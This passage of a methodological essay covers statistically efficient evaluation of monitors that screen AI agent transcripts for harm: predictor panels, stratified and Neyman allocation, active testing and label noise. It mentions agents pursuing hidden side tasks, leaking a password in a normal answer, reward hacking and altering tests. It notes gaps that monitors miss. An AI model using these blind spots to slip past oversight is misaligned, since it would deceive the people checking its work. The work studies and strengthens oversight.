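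Another option is a classifier trained on style alone. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can recognise which answer suits a particular user. To check whether style gave away the right answer, they trained one classifier on how often 150 function words such as "the" and "of" appear, and another on five numbers, including the answer's length and its average sentence length. Neither classifier got more than 65% right in any of the benchmark's three domains.

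Ma and colleagues conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the answers. That seems fair, but 65% accuracy isn't negligible when guessing gives 50% and the best reward model scores 72–76%. In each domain, the better style classifier is more than halfway from guessing to the best reward model. The comparison is rough because the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own data and the reward models weren't. A classifier like this has about the right accuracy for a panel of simple predictors.

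Small language models can also serve as predictors. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used three of them to select pairs of agent responses, one right and one wrong, for a test of reward models. Each small model compared the two responses in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first. From ten candidate pairs for each query, the team kept those on which the small models' accuracy was moderate or low. People then removed bad cases, leaving 1,136 of the 1,443 entries.

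Accuracy can't be calculated without labels, so this procedure selects mistakes, not disagreements, and the scores show the consequences. On the planning tasks the three small models averaged 32%, 45% and 46%, while three other small models that had no part in the selection scored 48–52%. One of the selecting models, Pixtral-12B, got just 18.9% on web planning. If it chose one of the two responses every time, reversing all its choices would give 81.1%, which is higher than any model Men and colleagues tested on those tasks. (A later section deals with test sets selected by the systems they compare.)

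The same three models could have selected disputed pairs without any labels. The evaluator would count a model's vote only if the model preferred the same response in both orders, because a model that always picks the first response would otherwise appear to disagree with itself on every pair. The evaluator would then keep the pairs on which the models' votes differed.

Predictors can also be too accurate. In another of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao examined, a word classifier picked out the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent, and judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels did as well or nearly as well. The researchers who inserted the errors had left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so the rule "choose the last step with reasoning" was right in 310 runs. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges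 without this training lost at most 9. If a panel includes a predictor that relies on such a giveaway, the disputed cases are the ones that the other predictors get wrong, so reversing those predictors' answers again gives a good score. The remedy is to train any classifier on transcripts from a different source, or to leave it out.

### How many predictors, and how different

With three yes-or-no predictors, the number of disputed cases is half the sum of the pairwise disagreements. If A and B disagree on a case, C must match one of them, so every disputed case counts as a disagreement in exactly two of the three pairs.

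disputed cases = (d_AB + d_AC + d_BC) / 2

The formula shows that a near-duplicate predictor adds few disputed cases. If B is a copy of A, then d_AB is zero and d_AC equals d_BC, so the formula gives d_AC, the number of cases A and C dispute by themselves. If all three are near-copies, they dispute very few cases. Suppose step count, word count and character count each flag 5,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and any two of them share 4,600 of their flags. Each pair then disagrees on 800 transcripts, and the three together dispute only 1,200. The three predictors in effect test one idea, that long transcripts are suspicious, and whatever this idea misses ends up among the agreed cases.

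To catch duplicates, UNMASK merges two rules only if their descriptions are similar and they fire on many of the same examples. It measures the overlap by dividing the number of examples on which both rules fire by the number on which at least one does. For step count and character count in the example above, this would be 4,600/5,400, or about 0.85.

Picking the most predictive words can fail in just this way. On a dataset of toxic online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their rules with the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity. All ten words were insults. UNMASK's ten rules also picked up mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks, and these mentions are a known source of false alarms in toxicity detectors. (Variety matters again when predictors help to decide which cases to label, as the next section explains.)

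A larger disputed stratum isn't necessarily better, though. Adding a predictor that flags a random 5% of the invented pool would raise the number of disputed transcripts from 8,000 to about 14,400, but the 6,400 new ones would be no harder than they were before. Using many predictors causes a similar problem, even if each one is useful. If each flagged 5% of transcripts independently, three predictors would disagree on 14% of the pool and ten on 40%. Most of that 40% would be transcripts that only one of the ten had flagged. Three to five predictors that use different kinds of information seem sensible, but this is a judgement and not an experimental finding.

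### Matching the share of cases they flag

Two predictors can disagree only because one flags more transcripts. If a keyword list flags 2% of transcripts and a small model flags 20%, they must disagree on at least 18% of them, even if they rank the transcripts in the same order. Disagreements caused only by different flag rates don't show which transcripts are difficult.

Using the same cutoff for every model doesn't prevent this. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested inexpensive language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. At a shared cutoff, Gemini had the lowest false-positive rate, while GPT-5 Nano rated many harmless responses as quite suspicious. If a panel included both models at this cutoff, they would disagree on many cases only because GPT-5 Nano tends to give higher suspicion ratings.

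It's better to rank the whole pool by each predictor's score and flag the same share from the top of each ranking. If two predictors each flag 5%, they can disagree on anywhere from zero to 10% of the pool, depending only on how much their lists overlap. This step requires no labels. Keyword counts produce many ties, so the evaluator has to choose a tie-breaking rule in advance. Reward-model comparisons are simpler because every predictor picks one answer from each pair, so there is no threshold to match.

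The evaluator also has to decide what share of transcripts each predictor flags. If the share is very small, most harmful transcripts will fall into the stratum that no predictor flags. If it is very large, the disputed stratum will consist mostly of ordinary work. A reasonable starting point is somewhat above the expected rate of harm. In the invented pool, where 3.09% of transcripts are harmful, each predictor could flag 5%. The totals would match the earlier table if 2,000 transcripts had three flags, 1,000 had two and 7,000 had one.

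### Scoring the disagreement

The simplest score is the split vote, which counts a case as disputed if the predictors don't all give the same answer. Vote entropy grades the split. If a share p of the predictors flag a case, its vote entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the predictors' votes, in bits, is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 1 when they divide evenly, which is the kind of case query by committee selects. With three predictors, entropy shows only whether the vote was split, because every two-to-one split gives 0.92. With five, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, so the evaluator can rank the disputed cases.

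Entropy is also the same whether one or two of the three predictors flag a transcript. Transcripts with two flags are more likely to be harmful if the predictors are any good, so the evaluator should record the number of flags too. It may be worth reporting the two groups separately if both are large enough.

The spread of probabilities measures how far apart the predictors are. Suppose each predictor flags the top 5% of transcripts. A transcript at the 94th percentile for two predictors and the 96th for the third gets a split vote, although all three rank it almost the same. Another transcript, at the 10th, 50th and 94th percentiles, gets a unanimous "harmless" although the predictors rank it very differently. The difference between the highest and lowest score, or the standard deviation, would show this disagreement.

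Probabilities can be compared meaningfully only if they are on the same scale, and a length rule doesn't produce probabilities. Percentile ranks, as in this example, avoid the problem, but they exaggerate small differences in the middle of the range, where many transcripts have almost the same score. The split vote is safer for strata that other people must be able to reproduce. The spread is more useful for deciding which cases to look at first within a stratum.

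### Three predictors for agent transcripts

Suppose the monitor has to catch agents that do something harmful while carrying out an ordinary task. One simple predictor can be based on the structure of the transcript, another on the tools the agent used, and a third on what the agent was doing.

The number of steps is enough as a first structural predictor, since an agent with a hidden second task usually needs extra steps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists other features that are just as easy to compute, including the number of different tools, immediate repeats of a call and the length of the tools' outputs. The evaluator could combine them in a small classifier, but this would require labelled transcripts from another source.

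The second predictor counts calls to tools that change something, such as those that send a message or delete a file. A keyword list can find many of these tools by name. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* uses a list of fourteen words, including "send", "delete" and "transfer". Judged against an AI assistant's classification of the tools, 96% of the tools the list flagged do change something, but the list found only 44% of the tools that do. Reading each tool's description would find more. The missed tools may not affect the final score much, because using the assistant's classification instead changed the AUROC of a simple detector by at most 0.024.

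The third predictor is a small language model that receives the user's request and the list of actions, and rates how suspicious the actions are from 0 to 100. It should come from a different developer than the monitor, since related models may make the same mistakes, which would then fall among the agreed cases. Small models will probably struggle with long transcripts, since even the four strongest judges in RH-Detect were 11–16 points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use than on the other four. That is acceptable in a simple predictor if it still does better than chance.

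Each predictor flags 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts. In this invented example, step count and the tool rule disagree on 5,400 transcripts, step count and the small model on 5,600, and the tool rule and the small model on 5,000. Half the sum is 8,000. Character count disagrees with step count on 800 and with the small model on 5,600, which makes it easy to compare possible panels:

| Panel | Disputed transcripts |
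|---|---|
| Step count and small model | 5,600 |
| Step count, character count and small model | 6,000 |
| Step count, tool rule and small model | 8,000 |

Character count adds 400 disputed transcripts and the tool rule adds 2,400, so the tool rule is the better third member unless its extra cases turn out to be easy. To check, the evaluator can run a monitor that isn't part of the evaluation on already labeled transcripts. If its recall and false-positive rate are about the same in the disputed stratum as elsewhere, the disputed cases aren't more difficult and the panel needs different members. The evaluator should then write down the predictors, flag rates and tie-breaking rules before scoring the monitor under test.

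Even a varied panel misses some cases. For example, all three predictors would probably pass a short run in which the agent only reads files and puts a password into an otherwise normal answer. *HACKTRACE* (2026) found a similar gap in its screening of coding agents. To save work, it first used a GPT-5.4 judge to label only the runs that passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit of the other runs found failed attempts to cheat, and judging all runs of those types added 8,413 positive cases.

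## Spending labels across the strata and recovering the overall score

Once the strata are fixed, the evaluator has to decide which transcripts to label. Suppose the evaluator can label 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts in the invented pool. Survey statisticians have long had a rule for dividing a sample between strata and a formula for combining the results.

### Estimating the overall score from unequal samples

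The evaluator draws a random sample from each stratum, labels it, and calculates M's accuracy on it. Putting these estimates (marked by hats) into the weighted sum from the first section gives the overall estimate:

estimated accuracy = w₁Â₁ + w₂Â₂ + w₃Â₃

The weights are known exactly because the simple predictors have already sorted every transcript. The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) however the evaluator divides the labels among the strata, as long as every stratum gets some and the transcripts to label are chosen at random within each stratum.

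Suppose the evaluator labels 508 agreed-harmless transcripts, 437 disputed ones and 55 agreed-harmful ones, and finds that M is wrong on 1, 109 and 3 of them, respectively. M is right on 887 of the 1,000, but 88.7% is far too low an estimate of its overall accuracy, because disputed transcripts make up nearly half the sample and only 8% of the pool. Weighting each stratum's accuracy by its share of the pool gives 0.90 × 99.80 + 0.08 × 75.06 + 0.02 × 94.55 = 97.72%. Each labelled transcript from the agreed-harmless stratum represents about 177 transcripts in the pool, and each disputed one represents about 18.

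The variance of the estimate (its average squared distance from the true value) is

variance = w₁²S₁²/n₁ + w₂²S₂²/n₂ + w₃²S₃²/n₃

where n is the number of labels in a stratum and S is the standard deviation of M's error there. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, a stratum with error rate p has S = √(p(1 − p)). This is near zero when M is almost always right and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when M is right half the time. The formula leaves out a small correction for sampling without replacement.

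### The allocation with the smallest error

The variance is smallest when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to w × S, a rule called Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if M's results there are hard to predict.

| Stratum | Share (w) | M's error rate | S | w × S | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed harmless | 0.90 | 0.2% | 0.045 | 0.0402 | 508 |
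| Disputed | 0.08 | 25% | 0.433 | 0.0346 | 437 |
| Agreed harmful | 0.02 | 5% | 0.218 | 0.0044 | 55 |

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then the sum of the w × S column divided by the square root of the number of labels. This gives 0.0792/√1000, or 0.25 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 labels has a standard error of 0.47 points and would need about 3,550 labels to reach 0.25.

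The disputed stratum gets more than five times as many labels as its size alone would justify, yet over half the labels still go elsewhere. The agreed-harmless stratum is so large that a small uncertainty about its error rate affects the overall score as much as a large uncertainty about the disputed cases. Other ways of dividing the 1,000 labels do worse:

| Allocation | Agreed harmless | Disputed | Agreed harmful | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed to match |
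|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 508 | 437 | 55 | 0.25 | 3,550 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.29 | 2,620 |
| Proportional to size | 900 | 80 | 20 | 0.42 | 1,260 |
| Nine-tenths disputed | 50 | 900 | 50 | 0.58 | 650 |

Most of the benefit comes from moving labels between strata, since stratifying without oversampling helps only about as much as 260 extra labels would. Moving too many is worse than not stratifying at all. An evaluator who uses 900 labels on the disputed cases learns M's accuracy there to within about 1.4 points, but estimates its overall accuracy less precisely than a random sample would.

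The best split also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For M's recall, it would be roughly 550, 340 and 110. However, 550 agreed-harmless transcripts would contain 0.55 harmful ones on average, too few to support an estimate (a later section covers rare harm in the agreed cases).

Among the agreed-harmless transcripts, 120 of M's 150 flags are wrong, but it makes only 60 mistakes among the 89,850 transcripts it passes. Splitting each stratum into the transcripts that M flags and those it passes therefore reduces the standard error to 0.16 points with the same 1,000 labels. The disputed cases still get slightly under half of the labels. These strata suit only M, so an evaluator who also wants to test N would have to divide the pool differently or split it by both monitors' verdicts.

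### When the error rates are unknown

Neyman allocation requires M's error rate in each stratum, which the evaluator is trying to find out. One solution is to label a small pilot sample first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI outputs, labels ten cases in each stratum, estimates S from them, and uses it to allocate the remaining labels. Before calculating S, it adds half a correct case and half an incorrect one to each stratum's count, so that the estimated variance isn't zero for a stratum with no mistakes in the pilot.

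In the invented pool, a pilot of ten agreed-harmless transcripts would contain none of M's mistakes 98% of the time. The adjusted accuracy would then be 10.5/11, or 95.5%, which makes S about 0.21, nearly five times its true value. If the pilot also found two mistakes among the disputed cases and none among the agreed-harmful ones, the final split would be 818 agreed-harmless, 154 disputed and 28 agreed-harmful cases. The standard error would be 0.32 points, which is worse than the ideal 0.25 but much better than random sampling. Without the adjustment, all 970 remaining labels would go to the disputed cases, leaving only ten for the agreed-harmless cases that make up 90% of the pool. The true standard error would then be about 1.3 points.

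Predictions can replace the pilot labels. If an AI judge gives a probability s that an answer is correct, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses s(1 − s) as a stand-in for the variance. It warns that this can give too few labels to a stratum that still contributes substantial uncertainty. This would happen if the judge were confidently wrong about a group of cases, or if simple predictors all missed the same harm.

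Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested these choices on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They divided each dataset into ten strata by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. The saving in labels over random sampling ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Neyman allocation based on poor predictions sometimes did worse than random sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, even though the classifier's accuracy on those images varied considerably.

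Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend allocating labels in proportion to stratum size by default, and using Neyman allocation only if the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time. For M, following this advice would lose most of the available benefit, since proportional allocation has a standard error of 0.42 points. They also used half of each dataset, with its labels, to calibrate the predictions, which someone with 1,000 labels for 100,000 transcripts can't do. A compromise is to use Neyman allocation with a generous minimum number of labels for each agreed stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which updates the allocation after every label, also recommends minimum quotas, because a plan that optimises one average may assign few labels to a small group that matters for safety.

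The evaluator can be overconfident even with the ideal allocation. A sample of 508 agreed-harmless transcripts contains one of M's mistakes on average, but 36% of the time it contains none. The estimate for this stratum is then 100%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 points for the overall score instead of 0.25.

### Active testing

Stratified sampling gives every case in a stratum the same chance of selection. Active testing gives each case its own probability. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced the method for a model that is already trained, when people have plenty of unlabelled test cases and can afford to label only a few. It works as follows:

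1. Train a surrogate, a separate model that estimates the probability of each possible label for a case.
2. For every unlabelled case, use these probabilities to calculate the expected loss of the model under test. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is the surrogate's probability that the model is wrong.
3. Draw one case at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss, and label it.
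4. Record the model's actual loss on that case and a weight that corrects for how likely the case was to be drawn.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label if this is affordable, then repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Average the weighted losses.

The weights come from an estimator called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. If there are N cases in the pool and M in the budget (here a number, not the monitor), and the m-th draw selects a case that had probability q, its weight is

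v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

At the m-th draw, N − m + 1 unlabelled cases remain, so uniform sampling gives q = 1/(N − m + 1), which makes the last bracket zero and the weight 1. When the budget is a small part of the pool, a case ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a weight of about 0.1. If the budget covers the whole pool, N − M is zero, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average.

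The estimate is unbiased only if every remaining case has a chance of being drawn. Labelling the most disputed cases in order would break this condition, and no weighting could correct the bias afterwards. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a case drawn with one gets a very large weight. Kossen and colleagues therefore set the minimum probability at 0.2 times the uniform probability, which limits the weights to about 5.

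In their tests on image classifiers, active testing matched random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. It needed about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When they chose cases by the model's uncertainty but left out the weights, they clearly overestimated the model's error, just as the raw 88.7% overestimates M's.

#### How far to favour the likely mistakes

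Kossen and colleagues start from an ideal case to derive the rule of sampling in proportion to expected loss. If the surrogate predicted each loss exactly, a single weighted draw would give the exact average. A panel of simple predictors provides much less information. If the surrogate used only M's error rate in each of the three strata of the invented pool, it would put 79 of the 1,000 labels in the agreed-harmless stratum and 877 in the disputed one. The standard error would be 0.47 points, the same as for random sampling, because the weight of 11.4 on any mistake found in the agreed-harmless stratum exactly offsets the benefit of moving labels out of it.

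With the minimum probability of 0.2, the agreed-harmless stratum gets about 163 labels and the standard error falls to 0.34. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the error rate lowers it further, to 0.26, because that stratum then gets about 475 labels, which is close to Neyman allocation. The rule based on expected loss can still work well if the surrogate identifies individual mistakes, as the image results show. When simple predictors only sort cases into broad groups, sampling should favor cases with high expected loss less strongly.

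#### What makes a good surrogate

A surrogate is useful if it predicts mistakes where the model makes them. Kossen and colleagues found that using larger networks in the surrogate and averaging the predictions of more networks both helped, but adding networks, which mainly increases variety, seemed to help more. Five small networks did better than one much larger network. In another test, with only 250 training images, the best surrogate for a neural network was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that works quite differently.

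The model under test is usually a poor surrogate for itself, because its predictions can't differ from its own answers. Selecting one network's test cases by its own uncertainty gave worse results than random sampling. This supports choosing simple predictors that differ from the monitor, although the evidence comes from image classifiers, not monitors.

Rules for selecting training data don't necessarily suit selecting test cases. Many of them avoid cases whose labels are inherently noisy, since more data can't remove that noise, and look for cases that would settle a disagreement between plausible models. But a noisy case still contributes to the error a test has to measure. If every member of a committee gives a transcript a 50% chance of being harmful, they agree perfectly and its label has little value for training, but M may well be wrong about it. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST,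 a popular selection rule of this kind did worse than sampling cases on which the model was uncertain. Training can also tolerate some bias in the loss, because it often partly cancels a second bias that training introduces and testing does not.

### Results on language models

Repeatedly retraining a surrogate is impractical if it is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They tested models from the Llama 2 family on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the estimate's squared error was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to reach the same error.

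A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times its size. The method also worked when the researchers selected cases by the surrogate's uncertainty, without running the larger model on the whole pool. This is encouraging for simple predictors, though a 7-billion-parameter model encodes far more information than a keyword list.

The method failed in only one setting, when the larger surrogate was used to test a model of the same size on movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset, and removing the suspect cases solved the problem. They also propose estimating the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much the average changes. After the first 100 labels, the resulting 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time in most runs.

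These methods work better on classification than on free-form answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend LURE to models that write out an answer, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the small surrogate was confident about a question that was difficult for the larger model, the question was unlikely to be selected and had a large weight, and a few such questions dominated the estimate.

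They returned to stratified sampling instead. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the question's stratum depends on the entropy of those answers, which is zero if all ten are the same. A version of Neyman allocation then divides the labels among the strata. This method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling, and 22.9% fewer on average. In a separate test on one benchmark, its squared error was 83.7% of that for random sampling, compared with 91.4% for allocation by stratum size and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

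The allocation is cautious because it adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result can't exceed 0.5. The most uncertain stratum therefore gets at most 1.67 times as many labels per question as a stratum with no apparent uncertainty. By contrast, in the ideal plan for M, a disputed transcript is almost ten times as likely to get a label as an agreed-harmless one.

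These savings are much smaller than the 3.5-fold saving in the invented pool. That pool is a favourable example because M's error rate is 125 times as high on disputed cases as on agreed-harmless ones. The four benchmarks contain exam-style and visual questions, where a small model's uncertainty probably separates right answers from wrong ones much less sharply. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how sharply the strata differ should expect a saving of perhaps a fifth to a third, though it could be larger.

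### Combining labels with predictions

The predictions can be used in the estimate itself, as well as to choose which cases to label. The difference estimator, which Fogliato and colleagues also tested, averages the predicted accuracy over the whole pool, then adds a correction for how far off the predictions were on the labelled cases. If the average prediction is that M will be right on 99% of transcripts, and M is right 1.3 points less often than predicted in a random sample, the estimate is 97.7%. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

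The difference estimator helps more when the predictions better distinguish the cases that the model gets right. With a random sample and perfectly calibrated predictions, only the variance that the predictions can't explain remains. If the predictions for M were its true accuracies in the three strata, that would be about 80% of the original variance. Proportional allocation gives the same improvement, and Fogliato and colleagues found that adding the correction after stratifying by the predictions made almost no further difference. The difference estimator is therefore most useful for a random sample that someone has already labelled.

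Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add the cost of the predictions to the calculation. A cheap "weak rater", such as a small language model, rates every case. An expensive "strong rater", such as a person, rates a random selection. If G is the weak rating, H is the strong one and π is the probability of asking for H, each case contributes

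G + (H − G)/π if the strong rater rates it, and G if not

The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of the average strong rating. When every case has the same probability of a strong rating, the cheapest plan sets it to

π = √( (cost of G / cost of H) × E / (V − E) )

where E is the average squared difference between the two ratings and V is the variance of the strong ratings. For example, suppose a person costs 100 times as much as the small model, the true ratings are half yes and half no (V = 0.25), and the small model is wrong on 10% of cases (E = 0.10). The formula gives 0.08, so a person should rate about one case in twelve. The total cost is about half that of having people rate everything, for the same precision.

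If E is as large as V, the weak rater doesn't help and every case should go to the strong one. When mistakes are rare, the weak rater must be very accurate to help. M is wrong on 2.28% of transcripts, so the variance of its errors is only 0.022. A weak rater that guesses yes or no on whether M is wrong would have to be right on about 98% of transcripts to help with this fixed probability.

The probability of sending a case to the strong rater can also vary between cases. The best policy makes it proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error, with a maximum of 1, so the most uncertain cases always go to the strong rater. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this policy to estimate how often one chatbot's answers were preferable to another's, and reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget. Both raters were language models, though, and the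 researchers had set the policy using comparisons between other chatbots. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, varying the probability was only slightly better than keeping it fixed, because the weak rater's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between cases. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly finds that stratified human review saves the most when the AI judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and badly in others.

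*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the correction. It uses the labels to train the surrogate, then averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. This avoids a weakness of LURE, which keeps the weights from early draws even after the surrogate has improved. The method did better than LURE on image classifiers, but its estimate is only as good as the surrogate. When Berrada and colleagues tried it with their fixed surrogates, it did significantly worse than LURE in most settings. Simple predictors are cruder still, so their guesses should help allocate the labels but shouldn't replace them.

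### DISCO and predicting the full score from disputed items

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing method to testing only on disputed cases. It was designed to make running models on large benchmarks less expensive, not to save on labelling. The method starts with a few hundred "source models" that have already taken the full test, ranks the items by how much these models disagree, and keeps the top 100. It then trains a predictor to estimate a model's full score from its outputs on those items, so a new model has to answer only those 100.

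One of their two disagreement scores takes the highest probability any source model gives each possible answer and averages these maxima. On a question with four options, the score is 0.25 if every model is certain of the same answer, and 0.5 if some are certain of one answer and the rest of another. It is also 0.25 if every model gives each option a 25% chance, because the models are unsure but don't disagree. The other score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every model gives a firm yes or no, the individual entropies are zero, so the score equals the vote entropy described in the previous section.

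Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a benchmark with about 14,000 exam questions, using older models as sources and newer ones as targets.

| Items kept | How the full score is estimated | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Accuracy on the items | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| 100 random | Trained predictor | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| 100 most disputed | Trained predictor | 1.07 | 0.987 |

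The predictor accounts for more than two-thirds of the reduction in error, and it works even with random items. Choosing disputed items accounts for most of the improvement in ranking. This makes sense, since an item that every model answers the same way can't help rank them.

They also prove that the item with the highest Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the most information about which source model produced the answer, and hence about that model's score. The proof assumes that the model being tested is drawn at random from the source models, that no two of them have the same score, and that the choice of model is the only source of randomness in the answers. It also covers only one item at a time, so the top 100 items could still largely repeat the same information.

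The number of source models required is a serious obstacle for anyone testing monitors. The rank correlation is 0.987 with 382 source models, 0.969 with 100, 0.844 with 30, and 0.652 with three. The result with 30 is worse than calculating accuracy on 100 random questions. Few evaluators have results from a hundred monitors on the same transcripts, and a panel of three to five simple predictors can't replace them. If nobody has run the source models yet, running them takes as much work as about 389 full tests of new models.

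The prediction can also fail when the new system is unlike the source models. Rubinstein and colleagues used the weaker half of their models as sources and the best 30% as targets, which left an accuracy gap of about 8 points. The rank correlation fell to 0.892, losing almost all of its advantage over random questions, which gave 0.874. They consider such a gap unrealistic because new models usually overlap with old ones in ability. That is reasonable for general language models, but a new monitor may be a different kind of system. For example, a probe that reads activations could make mistakes that no text-based monitor makes.

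The third monitor from the first section is an example of such a failure. It matches N on the disputed cases but raises 800 extra false alarms on the agreed-harmless ones. If the kept items are all disputed, it gives the same outputs as N on them, so any predictor must give the two monitors the same score. More source models would help only if some of them disagreed about the transcripts that cause those false alarms. The 508 agreed-harmless labels in the Neyman plan would include, on average, five or six of this monitor's mistakes and one of N's.

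## Labelling the disputed cases

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct, but people supply most labels, and they make mistakes or disagree about what counts as harmful. If simple predictors disagree about a case because it is unclear, people may also struggle to label it. The labels would then be least reliable in the stratum where the evaluator labels the largest share of cases.

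### Whether people struggle with the same cases

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that language models tend to disagree with one another more on texts that also divide people. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies and sampled 100 texts for each. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students (the authors themselves) labelled the texts from the same instructions.

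The same probably holds for a panel of small language models. But a length rule and a keyword list disagree for cruder reasons. For example, they may disagree on a long transcript without suspicious words, which may be easy for any reader to label. The evaluator can check this by having two people label a sample from each stratum and comparing how often the two labels differ across strata.

Judges also score lower when human labellers disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 when all five agreed, 0.80 when only a majority did, and 0.755 when the most common label had only a plurality. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge did worse on the contested turns or the labels for those turns were less reliable.

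### What random label errors do to the scores

Suppose labellers get 10% of the disputed cases wrong at random. A monitor then appears to make a mistake if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. With p for the monitor's true error rate and e for the labellers',

apparent error = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, M's error rate on the disputed cases in the invented pool appears to be 22.5 + 7.5 = 30% instead of 25%, and N's appears to be 13.5 + 8.5 = 22% instead of 15%. A perfect monitor appears to be wrong on 10%. The gap between M and N shrinks from 10 points to 8, and an evaluator who tested them on separate samples would need nearly twice as many labels to detect it.

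In RubricEval, about one label in seven on the Hard split was probably wrong, so assuming a 10% label error rate isn't pessimistic. An evaluator who knows the label error rate e can recover the true error rate as (apparent error − e)/(1 − 2e), but only if the label errors are random.

Labelling errors distort measured recall more than measured accuracy because only 15% of the disputed transcripts are harmful. Of the transcripts that the labellers call harmful, 39% would be harmless. M's measured recall would therefore be 59% instead of 80%, and a perfect monitor's would be 61% instead of 100%. The two measured figures would be this close because M wrongly flags some of the same harmless transcripts that the labellers wrongly called harmful, and these would count as correct detections.

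### When labellers use the same cues as the predictors

Labellers in a hurry may take the same shortcuts as the simple predictors, such as treating any long transcript as suspicious. Their errors then coincide with those of a monitor that relies on the same cue. With two possible labels, a monitor and a labeller who are both wrong give the same answer, so the monitor gets credit for its mistake. If b is the share of cases on which both are wrong,

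apparent error = p + e − 2b

Random errors make b equal to p × e, which gives the earlier formula. Now suppose M relies on the same misleading cue as the labellers, so it is also wrong on every case they mislabel, while N is right on all of those cases. M's apparent error rate is then 25 + 10 − 20 = 15%, and N's is 15 + 10 = 25%. M appears more accurate than N, although N is actually more accurate, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

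Labelling errors can also affect the agreed cases. If the labellers overlook the same kind of harm as all three predictors, their labels will repeat the predictors' mistakes, and these cases will appear to contain fewer errors than they do. As a check, the evaluator can relabel a small sample with much more time and information per case. If one predictor is clearly more accurate against the original labels than against the careful ones, the labellers were probably relying on the same cue as that predictor.

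### Difficult cases and cases with no settled answer

A difficult case has a right answer that a careful reader with enough information can find, whereas a case has no settled answer if informed readers applying the same rule can defend either label. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program might delete old log files to free disk space. If the rule only forbids "unauthorised" changes, it is unclear whether the agent broke it. On cases like this, a monitor's score mostly measures whether it interprets the rule the way the majority of labellers did.

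A single yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a rater found only one answer reasonable or both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such labels vary: people interpret the case differently, they make accidental errors, or they find both answers reasonable and have to pick one. Suppose 40% of raters accept only "harmless" and 60% accept both answers but choose "harmful" when they must pick. The majority label is then "harmful", although every rater accepts "harmless". Asking raters to select every reasonable answer, or adding a "maybe" option, would show how many accept both.

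The choice of question can change which judge ranks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual validation methods did 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several right answers.

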